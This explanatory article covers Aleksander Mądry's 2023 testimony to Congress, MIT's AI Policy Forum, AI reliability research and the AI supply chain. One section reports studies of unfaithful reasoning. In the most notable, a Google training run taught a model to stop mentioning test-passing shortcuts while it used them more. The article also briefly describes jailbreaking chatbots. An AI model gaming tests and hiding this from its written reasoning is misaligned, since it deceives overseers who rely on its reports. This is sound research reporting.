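# Aleksander Mądry's 2023 Testimony to Congress and His Work in MIT's AI Policy Forum

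## Who is Aleksander Mądry, and why did Congress ask him about AI?

Aleksander Mądry is a Polish computer scientist and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), best known for research on how and why artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail. On 8 March 2023 he testified about AI to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, and in June he testified to the Senate. By June he was on leave from MIT to work at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, where he later led the work on catastrophic risk. The House testimony therefore records his views from when he was still a full-time academic.

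That March, he was Cadence Design Systems Professor of Computing at MIT. He also directed the MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning, which works on making AI dependable enough to use outside a laboratory, and co-led the AI Policy Forum, an MIT effort to bring researchers and policymakers together. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the subcommittee, listed these posts when she introduced him. Her introduction is in the official transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023), which prints his name as "Mafdry", so a search for the correct spelling may miss it.

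Mądry's early work had little to do with AI. He earned his doctorate from MIT in 2011 for research on algorithms for graphs, which are networks of points and links, and taught at EPFL in Lausanne before joining the MIT faculty. He came to AI through optimization, the mathematics of finding the best value of some quantity. Training an AI model is an optimization problem because it means repeatedly adjusting the model until its errors on a set of example data are as small as possible.

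### Two ways for an AI system to fail

Two technical terms recur in Mądry's research and testimony. The first is adversarial vulnerability, the tendency of an AI system to fail when someone alters its input to cause a failure. The best-known example is a toy turtle from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), a paper Mądry cites in his statement to the House. Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues 3D-printed the turtle with a subtly altered surface pattern. People still recognise it as a turtle, but a standard image-recognition model labelled it a rifle from most angles.

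Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. It usually lowers accuracy, and it can happen without an attacker. Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, gave a good example at the hearing without using the term. Suppose a system learns to recognise a lung disease from thousands of scans, all from one group of similar people. It may do very well on patients like them and badly on everyone else, and a hospital that had tested it only on the first group would have no warning.

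Mądry's group was best known for work on the first of these problems. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), he and four co-authors proposed training a model on the most damaging small change an attacker could find for each picture, which became a standard defence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar, Tsipras, Mądry and colleagues found that image models rely on patterns that predict the right label but that people cannot see.

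The 2019 finding helps to explain what Mądry told Congress. If a model can reach the right answer in a way no person would recognise, an observer can't infer much from its correct answers about when it will start making mistakes. He made a similar argument about chatbots in his testimony, saying that because they are fluent, people are tempted to assume they work as a human expert would.

### What had changed by March 2023

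OpenAI had released ChatGPT fourteen weeks before the hearing. Another witness reminded the members that it had reached a million users in five days, and most of the discussion was about ChatGPT or similar tools.

ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. Mądry's submission to the subcommittee, *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), lists four more examples: the image generators DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Companies had released all five within the previous year. Mądry attributes their sudden success to the systems' enormous size and to the fact that anyone could direct them in plain English, without expertise.

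Mądry explains the second reason in his statement. ChatGPT works on a simple principle: given a passage, it produces a word that is likely to come next. After "Once upon a time, in a land far far" it suggests "away", and after a question about the capital of France it suggests "Paris". Engineers had built many earlier systems on the same idea, but at a much smaller scale. A system like ChatGPT learned from at least 160 times as much text as Wikipedia contains, and it had hundreds of billions of parameters, the internal numbers (Mądry calls them "knobs") that training adjusts. He cites outside estimates that ChatGPT had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and run.

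This is a fair lay explanation, but it omits that OpenAI had also tuned ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers. That tuning is much of the reason ChatGPT carried out instructions, when a plain next-word predictor might have continued the text of the instructions instead.

The testimony also depends on the term "base model", or "foundation model", which means a large, costly, general-purpose AI model on which other products are built. Mądry's example is GPT, the model underneath ChatGPT. Because of the cost, a company that wants software to sort job applications can't realistically build its own base model. It will build on another company's model or, more likely, buy a tool from a firm that has already done so.

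### The hearing

The new Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation devoted its first hearing to AI, under the title "Advances in AI: Are We Ready For a Tech Revolution?" Its parent, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, mostly investigates how the federal government works, and bills to regulate private technology companies usually go to other committees. Still, thirteen of the subcommittee's fourteen members attended, and the session lasted about two hours, according to MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress*. Mace called it the first House hearing on AI in that Congress, but acknowledged that the Senate had held one that morning, four hours earlier.

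She began with an opening statement on the promise and dangers of generative models, in which she called for guidelines on AI and a clear legal framework to hold companies accountable. Then she told the room that ChatGPT had written every word. She believed that no congressional hearing had opened that way before. The text was bland, with a wish for AI that is "ethical, transparent, and beneficial to society", and, presumably by design, nothing in it showed that a machine had written it.

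Mądry spoke second of four witnesses. The first was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who appeared as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit he had founded in 2021 to work on AI and other emerging technologies. He focused on competition with China. Scott Crowder, a vice president for quantum computing and a chief technology officer at IBM, spent most of his time arguing for federal spending on quantum research. Merve Hickok represented the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organisation that compares national AI policies and trains people to work on them. She answered the question in the hearing's title by saying that the country was not ready, because it lacked the necessary laws, public education and expertise in government.

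When Mace introduced Mądry, she gave no particular reason for choosing him, saying only that she looked forward to hearing about policy challenges and about moral and ethical questions. The make-up of the panel suggests that he was there as someone who studied AI models for a living but did not sell them. Schmidt spoke for national competitiveness, Crowder for a large technology company and Hickok for civil society, while Mądry was the only witness representing a university. Schmidt pointed to him as the person who could describe life at an institution without access to the largest models.

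Party seems to have mattered little. Mace and Connolly both emphasized their cooperation, and Connolly asked for a "flexible and robust framework", especially for the government's own use of AI. The Republican majority presumably invited Mądry, since the House Oversight Committee's web page for the hearing lists only Hickok as a minority witness, meaning one chosen by the Democrats.

Mądry also had a personal link to a book that Mace praised, *The Age of AI*. Schmidt wrote it with Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher, the dean of MIT's college of computing, whom Mądry thanks for help with his written statement. This link is at most a hint about how the subcommittee heard of him.

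### Three kinds of testimony

A witness before Congress usually leaves evidence in more than one form, and the forms differ in how much weight they can bear.

A witness submits a written statement to the committee, and it goes into the hearing record in full. It can be as long and technical as the witness likes and can include references. Mądry's is about eleven pages long, not counting the acknowledgements and bibliography, and is the best place to start for his considered position.

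The oral statement is the short version that a witness delivers in the room. Mace limited each witness to five minutes, and members then took turns questioning the panel. Witnesses' answers to these questions are unscripted, so they reveal a witness's instincts but are a less reliable guide to exact views.

After a hearing, members send a witness written questions, known as questions for the record. The witness replies in writing, with time to think and to consult others. Mace and Connolly each sent Mądry a set.

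### The four points of the written statement

Mądry lists four points at the start of his written statement:

1. AI systems, above all those that people can direct in ordinary language, will become deeply integrated into the economy and society.
2. These systems bring both promising opportunities and risks, and the country must balance the two carefully and ahead of time.
3. Thinking of AI as if it were human is unhelpful, and can be misleading, when the task is to regulate it.
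4. An AI supply chain is emerging, in which companies build AI products on top of one another's models, and it will make those products harder to rely on and to regulate while also deciding who holds power over AI.

At the hearing, Mądry combined the first two of his four points, leaving three. Little was lost, since many witnesses could have made either point in March 2023, and Mace had in effect just made the second herself, using ChatGPT's words. His warning about human intuition draws more on his research. His point about the supply chain was the most distinctive, and he told members they would have "a major blindspot" if they looked only at the other issues.

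### Timeline

- Late 2020: MIT founds the AI Policy Forum.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 8 March 2023: Mądry testifies to the House subcommittee.
- June 2023: He testifies to the Senate while on leave from MIT at OpenAI.
- Later in 2023: He sets up OpenAI's Preparedness team, which evaluates the company's models for severe dangers.
- 2024: OpenAI moves him to a different role in its research organisation, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Fortune (2025) describes the new job as related to AI reasoning.
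- May 2026: He resigns from OpenAI. AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, a brief summary of a report in The Verge, gives his plan as a new venture on the economic effects of AI.
- October 2026: News breaks that he is going back. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reports on 23 October that he will work with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.
- Present post: Mądry works at OpenAI on the dangers of AI, alongside Pachocki, according to Money.pl's *Polak wraca do giganta AI* (2026), published on 1 November. A second article the next day, Money.pl's *Nikt nie jest przygotowany* (2026), also describes him as a professor at MIT.

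## What was MIT's AI Policy Forum, and what did Mądry do there?

The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing launched the AI Policy Forum in October 2020. The forum brought researchers, public officials and company executives together to work out practical policies for AI. Its last public event took place in September 2022, just over five months before Mądry testified to the House. Before ChatGPT came out, Mądry had set out the core of his supply-chain argument in interviews for the forum.

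### From principles to practice

By 2020, dozens of documents had set out principles for AI, such as fairness, transparency and privacy. These principles were easier to agree with than to apply. A bank regulator, for example, might accept that lending software should be fair but not know what tests to require of lenders. The AI Policy Forum promised on its website to take "the next step" and give governments and companies concrete guidance.

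The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, reported the original plan in *Schwarzman College of Computing launches AI Policy Forum* (2020). The forum would last a year. Task forces, each led by an MIT researcher, would study mobility, finance, health care, climate change and food supply. Each would write a report that would feed into an "AI Policy Framework" for officials making decisions. The organisers planned a summit for May 2021 and another event at MIT that autumn. They would measure their impact by "clear action from governments and companies".

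The plan soon narrowed to finance, health care and mobility (in practice, mostly self-driving vehicles). The organisers doubted that any country would have a single national AI policy. They explained in a press notice, MIT News' *MIT researchers*, that they expected separate policies for the different ways people encounter AI.

Daniel Huttenlocher, the dean of the college, chaired the forum, with Mądry, Asu Ozdaglar and Luis Videgaray as co-chairs. Ozdaglar headed MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science. Videgaray, a lecturer at MIT's Sloan School of Management, had been Mexico's finance minister and then its foreign minister. The forum's steering committee included former Australian foreign minister Julie Bishop, Google senior vice president James Manyika, and Andrew Wyckoff of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

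Mądry, who was known for his work on image recognition, co-chaired the task force on finance. Lenders were already using machine learning to decide who got a loan, and many of them bought the software from other companies, so they depended on models they had not built and may not have been able to check.

### Three events

The first symposium took place online over two half-days, on 6 and 7 May 2021. The three task forces presented preliminary recommendations to an audience of regulators, academics and advocates. The speakers included Mądry; Manuela Veloso, the head of AI research at JP Morgan Chase; and Stephanie Lee, a managing director at the investment firm BlackRock. MIT's press notice did not include the recommendations. *AI Policy Forum*, an invitation from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), called the event a "preview". The main event was due that autumn, but MIT's later list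 of the forum's events has nothing between May 2021 and May 2022.

The second symposium, on 19 May 2022, was also online. Its four panels covered the design of AI laws, auditing, medical data and self-driving vehicles. The most specific proposals came from the medical group. Marzyeh Ghassemi and David Sontag of MIT had worked with Ziad Obermeyer of Berkeley on a series of expert sessions about giving researchers better access to health data while protecting patients' privacy. MIT News' *Exploring emerging topics in artificial intelligence policy* lists some of the group's recommendations:

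- Update regulations so that institutions can more easily share data under legal "safe harbors", like the one US health-privacy law provides for records stripped of identifying details.
- Expand funding for private health institutions to prepare datasets.
- Remove obstacles to research on health data that the federal government has created.

The group promised a full report soon afterwards.

Mądry sat on the auditing panel, which Videgaray moderated. The other panellists were Diane Lye of the bank Capital One, Elham Tabassi of the US standards agency NIST, and Renaud Vedel, who coordinated AI policy for the French government. In the programme, the AI Policy Forum described a growing consensus that auditing should be central to any AI regulation, but added that nobody yet knew how to do it on a large scale. Outsourcing and the use of large "core" models made it even harder. On the panel about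 laws, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain said regulators struggle with timing because they seem to have only two phases, "too early to tell" and "too late to do anything about it". He thought this might justify some regulation even at the early stage.

The summit on 28 September 2022 had the most senior speakers of the three events. OODA Loop's *From AI Principles to AI Practice at a Global Scale* reproduces the programme. Mathias Cormann, the secretary-general of the OECD, took part in one of the opening conversations, and panels covered international AI rules, consumer lending and social media. The forum put recordings online.

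Mądry's part in the summit was a public conversation with Eric Schmidt, who later testified at the same House hearing. The programme does not list a topic. The conversation is a more direct connection between the two men than Schmidt's book with Huttenlocher, but it does not show that Schmidt had anything to do with Mądry's invitation to testify.

### What Mądry argued in 2022

The college interviewed the three co-chairs before each of the 2022 events. In MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Q&A* (2022), published on 11 May, the interviewer asked Mądry which technical trends could have an immediate effect on policy. He answered that organisations using machine learning were increasingly paying others to create the training data and even to train the models, and that a service could pass through a chain of businesses before it reached a consumer.

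He saw several problems in this. Responsibility becomes fragmented when many companies contribute to one product. Risks can arise at the "seams", where one company's work meets another's. If only a few suppliers serve the whole market, they may create a "mono-culture", a term from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if every field has the same variety. In AI, a flaw in one widely used model could cause instability or exclude the same people everywhere. Mądry added that very large "foundation" models, such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3, made all these problems worse.

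This was more than six months before ChatGPT was released, so the supply-chain part of his testimony can't have been a reaction to it. But his emphasis did change. In May 2022 he started from outsourcing and treated foundation models as a complication. His House statement puts the base model at the top of the chain, and much of its argument is about how few companies could afford to make one.

In the September interview, MIT News' *Q&A*, he gave a more general answer about trustworthy AI. He said that AI is not a "natural, preordained phenomenon" because people build it and make design decisions. Business considerations drive most of those decisions, he said, but laws, regulations and industry standards can change the incentives. He wanted governments to make rules that recognised the value of using AI as well as its "downsides, pitfalls, and impossibilities", and to keep revising them.

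This is sensible, but rather thin for a forum devoted to practical policy, since he did not propose any rules. Videgaray was more specific in the same interview. He pointed out that lenders in the US and many other countries must explain to customers why they have refused a loan, and that machine learning makes this difficult. Financial technology companies were supplying the software for assessing borrowers to both large banks and small credit unions. He asked who was accountable when a system reached the customer through several layers of outsourcing, and how regulators could still do their jobs.

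### Gensler's warning about relying on one provider

The best-known remark from the summit came from Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Huttenlocher interviewed Gensler, who had taught at MIT Sloan. "If someone is relying on open-AI, that's a concentrated risk," Gensler said, in a quotation MIT News took from Politico. He added that many financial technology companies could build on top of it, which would create a node "every bit as systemically relevant as maybe a stock exchange".

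Gensler probably meant the company OpenAI, despite Politico's spelling. A computer failure at a single broker hurts that broker's customers, but a failure at a stock exchange affects everyone who trades there. His point was that an AI provider could become similarly central without anyone deciding that it should, and without the supervision that an exchange receives.

According to Vereckey's fuller account of the conversation, *SEC's Gary Gensler on how artificial intelligence is changing finance*, Gensler thought a financial crisis in 2027 or 2034 might originate in predictive data analytics, but he saw no need for AI-specific regulations because existing laws already protected investors and financial stability. He also asked academics and computer scientists to help work out how an algorithm could be neutral, so that it would not put a platform's profits ahead of its customers.

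Mądry gave a similar warning in his House statement. If many financial institutions used the same language model to help manage assets, he wrote, the financial system might become prone to "herd-behavior and hidden fragilities". Herding here means firms with the same information make the same trades at the same time, which can turn a fall in prices into a crash.

Gensler had written about the danger with his research assistant before he joined the SEC. Their paper, *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (Gensler and Bailey, 2020), came out within weeks of the forum's launch, so the forum should not be credited with his concern. When he repeated the warning in July 2023, he cited that paper, according to Fortune (2023), and added that generative AI had made the challenges more likely.

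### From the forum to Congress

Mądry's statement also echoes the forum on subjects other than finance. He told the House that the benefits of AI were "hardly preordained" and that monitoring its risks, for example through auditing, should be a top priority. Videgaray had asked about explaining loan refusals, and Mądry made a broader point about laws that require decision-makers to justify themselves. He argued that a chatbot's account of its own reasoning would not satisfy the purpose of such a law. He also raised the question of who is responsible for a layered product, using hiring software as his example instead of lending software.

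The forum had divided its work by sector, on the view that each use of AI needed its own policy. That approach is harder to apply to a base model, which serves many sectors at once. A defect in the model can reach hospitals, banks and employers together, and a regulator responsible for only one of them may not notice. The forum had already begun to look beyond individual sectors in 2022, when two of its four panels concerned laws and auditing in general.

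In the testimony's acknowledgements, Mądry thanks Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Videgaray, the forum's chair and Mądry's two fellow co-chairs. He also thanks two younger researchers, Sarah Cen and Andrew Ilyas. Ilyas had worked with him on the 2019 study of adversarial examples. When the group republished the testimony online in May 2023, it listed Cen, Ilyas, Mądry and Videgaray as authors.

The statement is therefore best read as the work of a small group, and only Mądry answered for it publicly. It was not an official position of the forum. On the disclosure form that witnesses submit to the U.S. House of Representatives (2023), he listed his titles as professor and director of his research centre but did not mention the forum.

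### The newsletter and the national security course

The republished testimony appeared in *Thoughts on AI Policy*, a free Substack newsletter. Its main series, on the deployment of AI, began on 3 April 2023, less than four weeks after the House hearing. The series covers supply chains, competition among AI providers and proposals for regulation. Aspen Hopkins and Isabella Struckman wrote most of it with Cen, Ilyas, Mądry and Videgaray. A second series, on accountability and transparency, followed in September 2023. Martha Minow, a Harvard law professor and member of the forum's steering committee, helped write it.

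The bylines matter for establishing Mądry's own views. He is an author of the early posts on supply chains and of the September series, but not of the August post that makes three proposals for regulating AI. He was on leave at OpenAI by then, which may be why. He is listed as an author again on a post about supply chains dated 19 January, presumably in 2024.

Mądry also helped lead a three-day course at MIT called AI for National Security Leaders. It was separate from the forum but similarly aimed to give people in authority enough technical understanding to make decisions about AI. MIT's *Educating National Security Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* traces the idea to discussions with US Air Force leaders in 2019. Major John Radovan and his team at a joint Air Force and MIT programme began building the course in February 2020. After a pilot, they brought in Mądry and other faculty to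 refine it. The new version started in summer 2022, and the fifth group of students finished in April 2023.

Mądry and Roberto Fernandez, a professor of management, were the course's faculty directors. Fernandez said the aim was to create "smart consumers at the command level". The students came from every branch of the US military and from some NATO allies. Chase reported for the Air Force that one session drew more than 30 officials. Students spent the first day and a half learning how machine learning works and how it goes wrong, including through adversarial manipulation. The course then turned to how a military unit could adopt AI.

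MIT Sloan Executive Education's *AI for National Security Leaders* still lists the course at $5,900 but gives no date for the next session. It names Mądry among the faculty as a visiting professor.

### What became of the forum, and did it influence policy?

MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *MIT AI Policy Forum* now describes the forum in the past tense, as "a global effort" that held three events "during its tenure", the last of them the September 2022 summit. The college doesn't say when or why the forum closed. Mace introduced Mądry as a co-leader in March 2023, so the forum presumably continued in some form after the summit. The AI Policy Forum website was still online in December 2026, but its news page had a database error at the top.

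The forum set out in 2020 to prompt action from governments and companies, and by that standard it has little to show. MIT's retrospective credits it with no law, regulation or company policy, and mentions neither the planned AI Policy Framework nor any published report from the task forces. Ozdaglar said in 2022 that the forum did much of its work "behind the scenes" in small groups, so it may have had effects that were never made public. Regulators did attend, including Erie Meyer, the chief technologist of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who was on the summit's consumer lending panel. But attendance is weak evidence of influence, and Gensler had already formed his opinion before he arrived.

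The forum reached policymakers most clearly through the people who ran it. Mądry's testimony is the best example, since it put the co-chairs' questions about outsourcing and accountability into the congressional record. Videgaray later led a panel of experts that advised the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of large advanced economies. They received the panel's report in December 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence and economic and financial policymaking*. The report covered, among other subjects, the risk that AI poses to financial stability.

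## What did he tell the House about AI's reliability, and has it held up?

Mądry told the House that AI systems fail on unfamiliar data, that people can manipulate them, and that chatbots write so fluently that users may not notice their mistakes. He also warned against thinking of AI as human. His claims about reliability still hold for the best models of late 2026, although those models make far fewer mistakes than ChatGPT did in 2023. His description of AI as a mere extractor of patterns has not held up.

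### From image recognition to chatbots

In his written statement, Mądry called AI systems "brittle", meaning that their performance falls quickly on unfamiliar data. He named two well-studied problems of this kind, distribution shift and adversarial vulnerability. He argued that both had carried over from older AI systems, which he had studied for years, to large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT.

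When discussing distribution shift, he cited two documents from the standards agency NIST. Their lead author, Elham Tabassi, had served with him on the AI Policy Forum's auditing panel. He also cited computer science papers on adversarial vulnerability, including one in which Szegedy and colleagues (2014) made image models mislabel pictures by making changes too small for a person to see.

Mądry thought that language models make two kinds of error when they rely too much on their training data. If a question is unlike anything in that data, the model may "hallucinate", or give a fluent but false answer. If a question only looks familiar, the model may answer a different one. His example was a variation on an old riddle that asks whether a pound of feathers weighs less than a pound of gold. Mądry's version compared one pound of feathers with two pounds of gold. ChatGPT still gave the answer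 to the original riddle, that they weigh the same, probably because the original appeared so often in its training data.

The riddle fits his earlier research. The wording of a famous riddle usually predicts the right answer, as did the patterns his group found in image models in 2019, so a model can do well by relying on the wording until someone changes a number.

Hallucination fits less well, as another of his examples shows. When someone asked ChatGPT how many countries start with the letter V, it answered that there were none. Asked to confirm, it replied that it was sure, but that a new country might have appeared since September 2021. Vietnam, Venezuela, Vanuatu and Vatican City must all have appeared many times in its training data, so the unfamiliar part was probably the task of sorting countries by first letter.

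He then discussed people who deliberately make a system misbehave. Users had coaxed chatbots into professions of love, threats and inappropriate content by wording their requests cleverly. Mądry called this "prompt engineering", but that term now usually means writing good instructions for ordinary purposes, and the attack is better known as "jailbreaking". He thought these cases were largely innocuous, but the method is the one he knew from image recognition, where the attacker keeps changing the input until the system produces the output the attacker wants. He added that even AI experts had a very poor understanding of the extent of all these problems.

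### Do current models still fail in these ways?

In November 2026, Google researchers published a direct test in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They had 18 models answer 544 questions six times each. The questions are meant to be easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture with no steam rising from them. They come in 136 groups of four. The four questions in a group test the same skill with different names, wording or layout.

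On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on each of four tries. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. Yet in every group, all five could get at least one of the sixteen answers right, so they had the ability but did not apply it consistently.

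Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Inconsistent answers are a problem for anyone who tests a product before using it, because a model can pass the test and then get the same question wrong a week later.

Small changes to a question still matter. Among the 12 best models, when a group of four questions caused trouble, usually only one of the four was responsible. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version, which produced 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three versions combined.

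The feathers-and-gold mistake also appeared in the test. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and either solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. These cases make up less than 1% of all answers, so the problem has shrunk a great deal. Far more often, in 73% of the wrong answers, the model misread a picture. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with text.

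The way Kelly and colleagues built the test is also relevant to manipulation, because they went looking for failures and nearly always found them. They began with 321 questions and looked for four variations on each that would make at least one of seven models answer wrongly. They succeeded with 315. This was a low bar, because one wrong answer in 28 tries was enough. Also, nobody was trying to make a model do anything harmful.

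Because of that selection, the scores also don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions. People working without tools correctly answered 91% of the questions they were given from the final set, which is lower than the best models' scores on a single try. Each person saw only one version of a question and answered it once, so nobody knows how people would do on the stricter measure. The results support Mądry's claim that AI is not fully reliable, but they don't show that it is less reliable than a person.

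### Mistakes that sound right

Mądry spoke most plainly about reliability when Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked about AI's potential risks. According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, Mądry began with "something I research myself", which is that nobody can fully rely on the technology. He said it usually works, but "you might not realize when it's not working".

ChatGPT's unreliability became a public problem because its wrong answers looked just like its right ones, with no error message to warn users. Mądry wrote that people tend either to believe such an answer outright or to believe that they understand the reasoning behind it.

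Measuring whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the correct answer has since become standard. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, scores this separately from factual accuracy in a test called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second for factual accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but puts Astra's hallucination rate at 59%.

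For example, if a model with a rate of 59% answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, it would give about 24 false answers and decline to answer the other 16.

Mądry's explanation, that models rely too heavily on their training data, accounts for why a model lacks an answer but not why it guesses. Companies have a reason to tolerate guessing, because Artificial Analysis gives factual accuracy twice as much weight as avoiding false answers in its main ranking of models.

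A model can also warn the reader by expressing doubt. When Anthropic's models got a question wrong in the Google researchers' test, they hedged or offered an alternative 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. An Anthropic model labelled these answers, and when a Google model relabelled them, the order was the same but the gap was smaller. Kelly and colleagues didn't label correct answers, so the models may hedge just as often when they are right, which would make the hedging of little use.

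This evidence covers only what models write, but Mądry's claim was also about readers. Tests of models can't settle whether people believe what they read, or whether heavy use of AI could erode people's ability to think for themselves, which was another of his worries.

He expected AI to make fewer mistakes as it improved, but argued that this would not be enough and that helping people check what AI produces should be a key goal of policy, technology and education. If errors become rare, users have less reason to check and may be more likely to miss a serious one.

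### Why a chatbot's explanation may not explain anything

Mądry told the House that asking a chatbot to explain its own decisions would be a "misguided" way to comply with laws that require decision-makers to give reasons. Such laws apply to the loan refusals that Videgaray had discussed.

A language model can give a false reason for its own decision because it produces the text that best fits the question. Suppose a model turns down a loan application because the applicant's address resembles those of people who defaulted, and a clerk asks it why. The usual reason for refusing a loan is that the applicant has too much debt, so the model may well write that in clear, polite English, even if debt had nothing to do with it. The applicant would then pay off debts and be refused again.

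Researchers have since tested how well models report the causes of their answers. Since late 2024, companies have sold "reasoning models", which write out their working before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test in which the company's researchers slipped hints about the right answer into questions. When a model used a hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%.

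Training can make the problem worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described an accident at Google involving a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes a test without doing the job. By mistake, the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model learned to stop mentioning shortcuts, and its use of them did not fall. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

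- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Signs of actual shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%.
- The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a similar run where the penalty did not depend on the written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, so penalizing the reasoning probably caused the drop. The training run was small and not part of any released model, but it suggests that a law punishing companies for unacceptable explanations might teach their models to write acceptable ones without changing how they make decisions.

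Both experiments were about reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Mądry was talking about explanations requested afterwards, which are presumably even less dependable because the model has already decided. But the experiments show only that a reader can't tell which explanations are true by reading them, not that the explanations are always false.

A loan officer can also give a tidy reason for a decision that really rested on something else, and the law accepts that. But unlike an AI system, the officer can lose their job, and a court can question them under oath.

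An auditor can check an AI model without relying on the model's explanations of its decisions, by giving it the same application a thousand times and changing one detail each time. Nobody could do this with a loan officer. Artificial Analysis now runs a simple test of this kind, which checks whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded.

Mądry called for a "robust technical and legal framework" for decisions made by AI, but did not propose a specific replacement for explanation laws. He cited three papers by legal and technical scholars. One argues for a right to contest an AI decision. In another, Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan argue that a person should be able to claim to be an exception to a rule drawn from data. AI decisions are even harder to explain when several companies have contributed to one product, a problem Mądry's group later studied.

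### Are they "simply pattern extractors"?

Mądry argued that people misjudge AI because they talk to it in ordinary language and so think of it as human. He wrote that these tools are "simply pattern extractors" that apply a simple principle at a massive scale. He cited an essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had compared ChatGPT to a blurry, compressed copy of the web.

He was more careful about the word "reasoning". He put it in quotation marks and explained in a footnote that leading researchers disagreed about whether it applied to ChatGPT. Three months later, in a passage about teaching the public not to treat AI as human, Mądry told the Senate that AI "merely mimics reasoning—at least as of now".

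He was right to add the last five words. Kelly and colleagues list a proof of the Riemann hypothesis among the recent achievements of language models. Mathematicians had been unable to prove the hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, since 1859. The version of the proof they cite, from 20 November 2026, is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They also list AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for moving fluids.

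It's hard to see what "mimics" could mean here, since no proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed for a model to copy, and a text that only looked like a proof would have failed the computer's check. Models do learn roughly by extracting patterns, but if that can produce such results, the phrase "extracting patterns" puts no limit on what AI can do, and "simply" is the wrong word.

The phrase may not even distinguish AI from people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares how people and language models handle everyday problems about cause and effect. Changing a single word led both to make similar mistakes. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 problems that involve finding the best explanation for something. People's answers were right 49% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models failed, and 85%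 of the time on problems that at least three-quarters solved. The researchers took this as evidence that the models were reasoning about the problems and had not simply memorised them.

Mądry's practical advice holds despite all this, because people's and models' abilities still differ in ways that are hard to guess. In the tests for Humanity's First Exam, models tended to do better on the kinds of question that people found harder. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but were among the tasks on which the models were least accurate. We would trust a person who could prove a famous theorem to count the mugs on a table, but we can't safely assume the same of an AI.

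## What is the AI supply chain, and why did he say it matters?

The AI supply chain is the network of models, datasets and organisations that contribute to an AI product. Mądry told the House that a few companies would make the base models and many others would build on them. He thought this would spread mistakes widely, make it hard to say who was responsible for them, and give the companies at the top a lot of control. The argument is broadly sound, but he overstated the contrast with ordinary software and left out the chips and data centres that the models run on.

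### The hiring example

In his written statement, Mądry explained the idea with a company that wants to use AI to hire people. It would probably combine models from several other firms, which might in turn have built theirs on models from firms further up. With a few details filled in, the chain works like this:

1. A developer makes a base model such as GPT, which can handle almost any task involving text.
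2. Other firms build specialised tools on it. One tool summarises documents, another turns speech into text, and another picks out key facts.
3. A software company uses these tools in a hiring product that reads CVs and condenses recordings of job interviews.
4. An employer buys the product and uses it to decide whom to hire.

Mądry calls the base model's end of the chain "upstream" and the employer's end "downstream". His diagram puts a podcast app and a personal assistant on the same level as the hiring product, so a fault in the speech-to-text tool could affect seemingly unrelated products. He wrote that a typical chain has many layers. The employer may deal only with the company that sold it the product and never learn which base model the product relies on.

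### Why there are few companies upstream and many downstream

A base model is very expensive to make but cheap to use. Eric Schmidt told the same hearing that the largest language models cost $100 million to $200 million to build. He said that training was the expensive part and that having a trained model answer questions was "quite simple". A start-up that sells hiring software can't spend $100 million on a model, but it can pay a small fee each time it uses someone else's.

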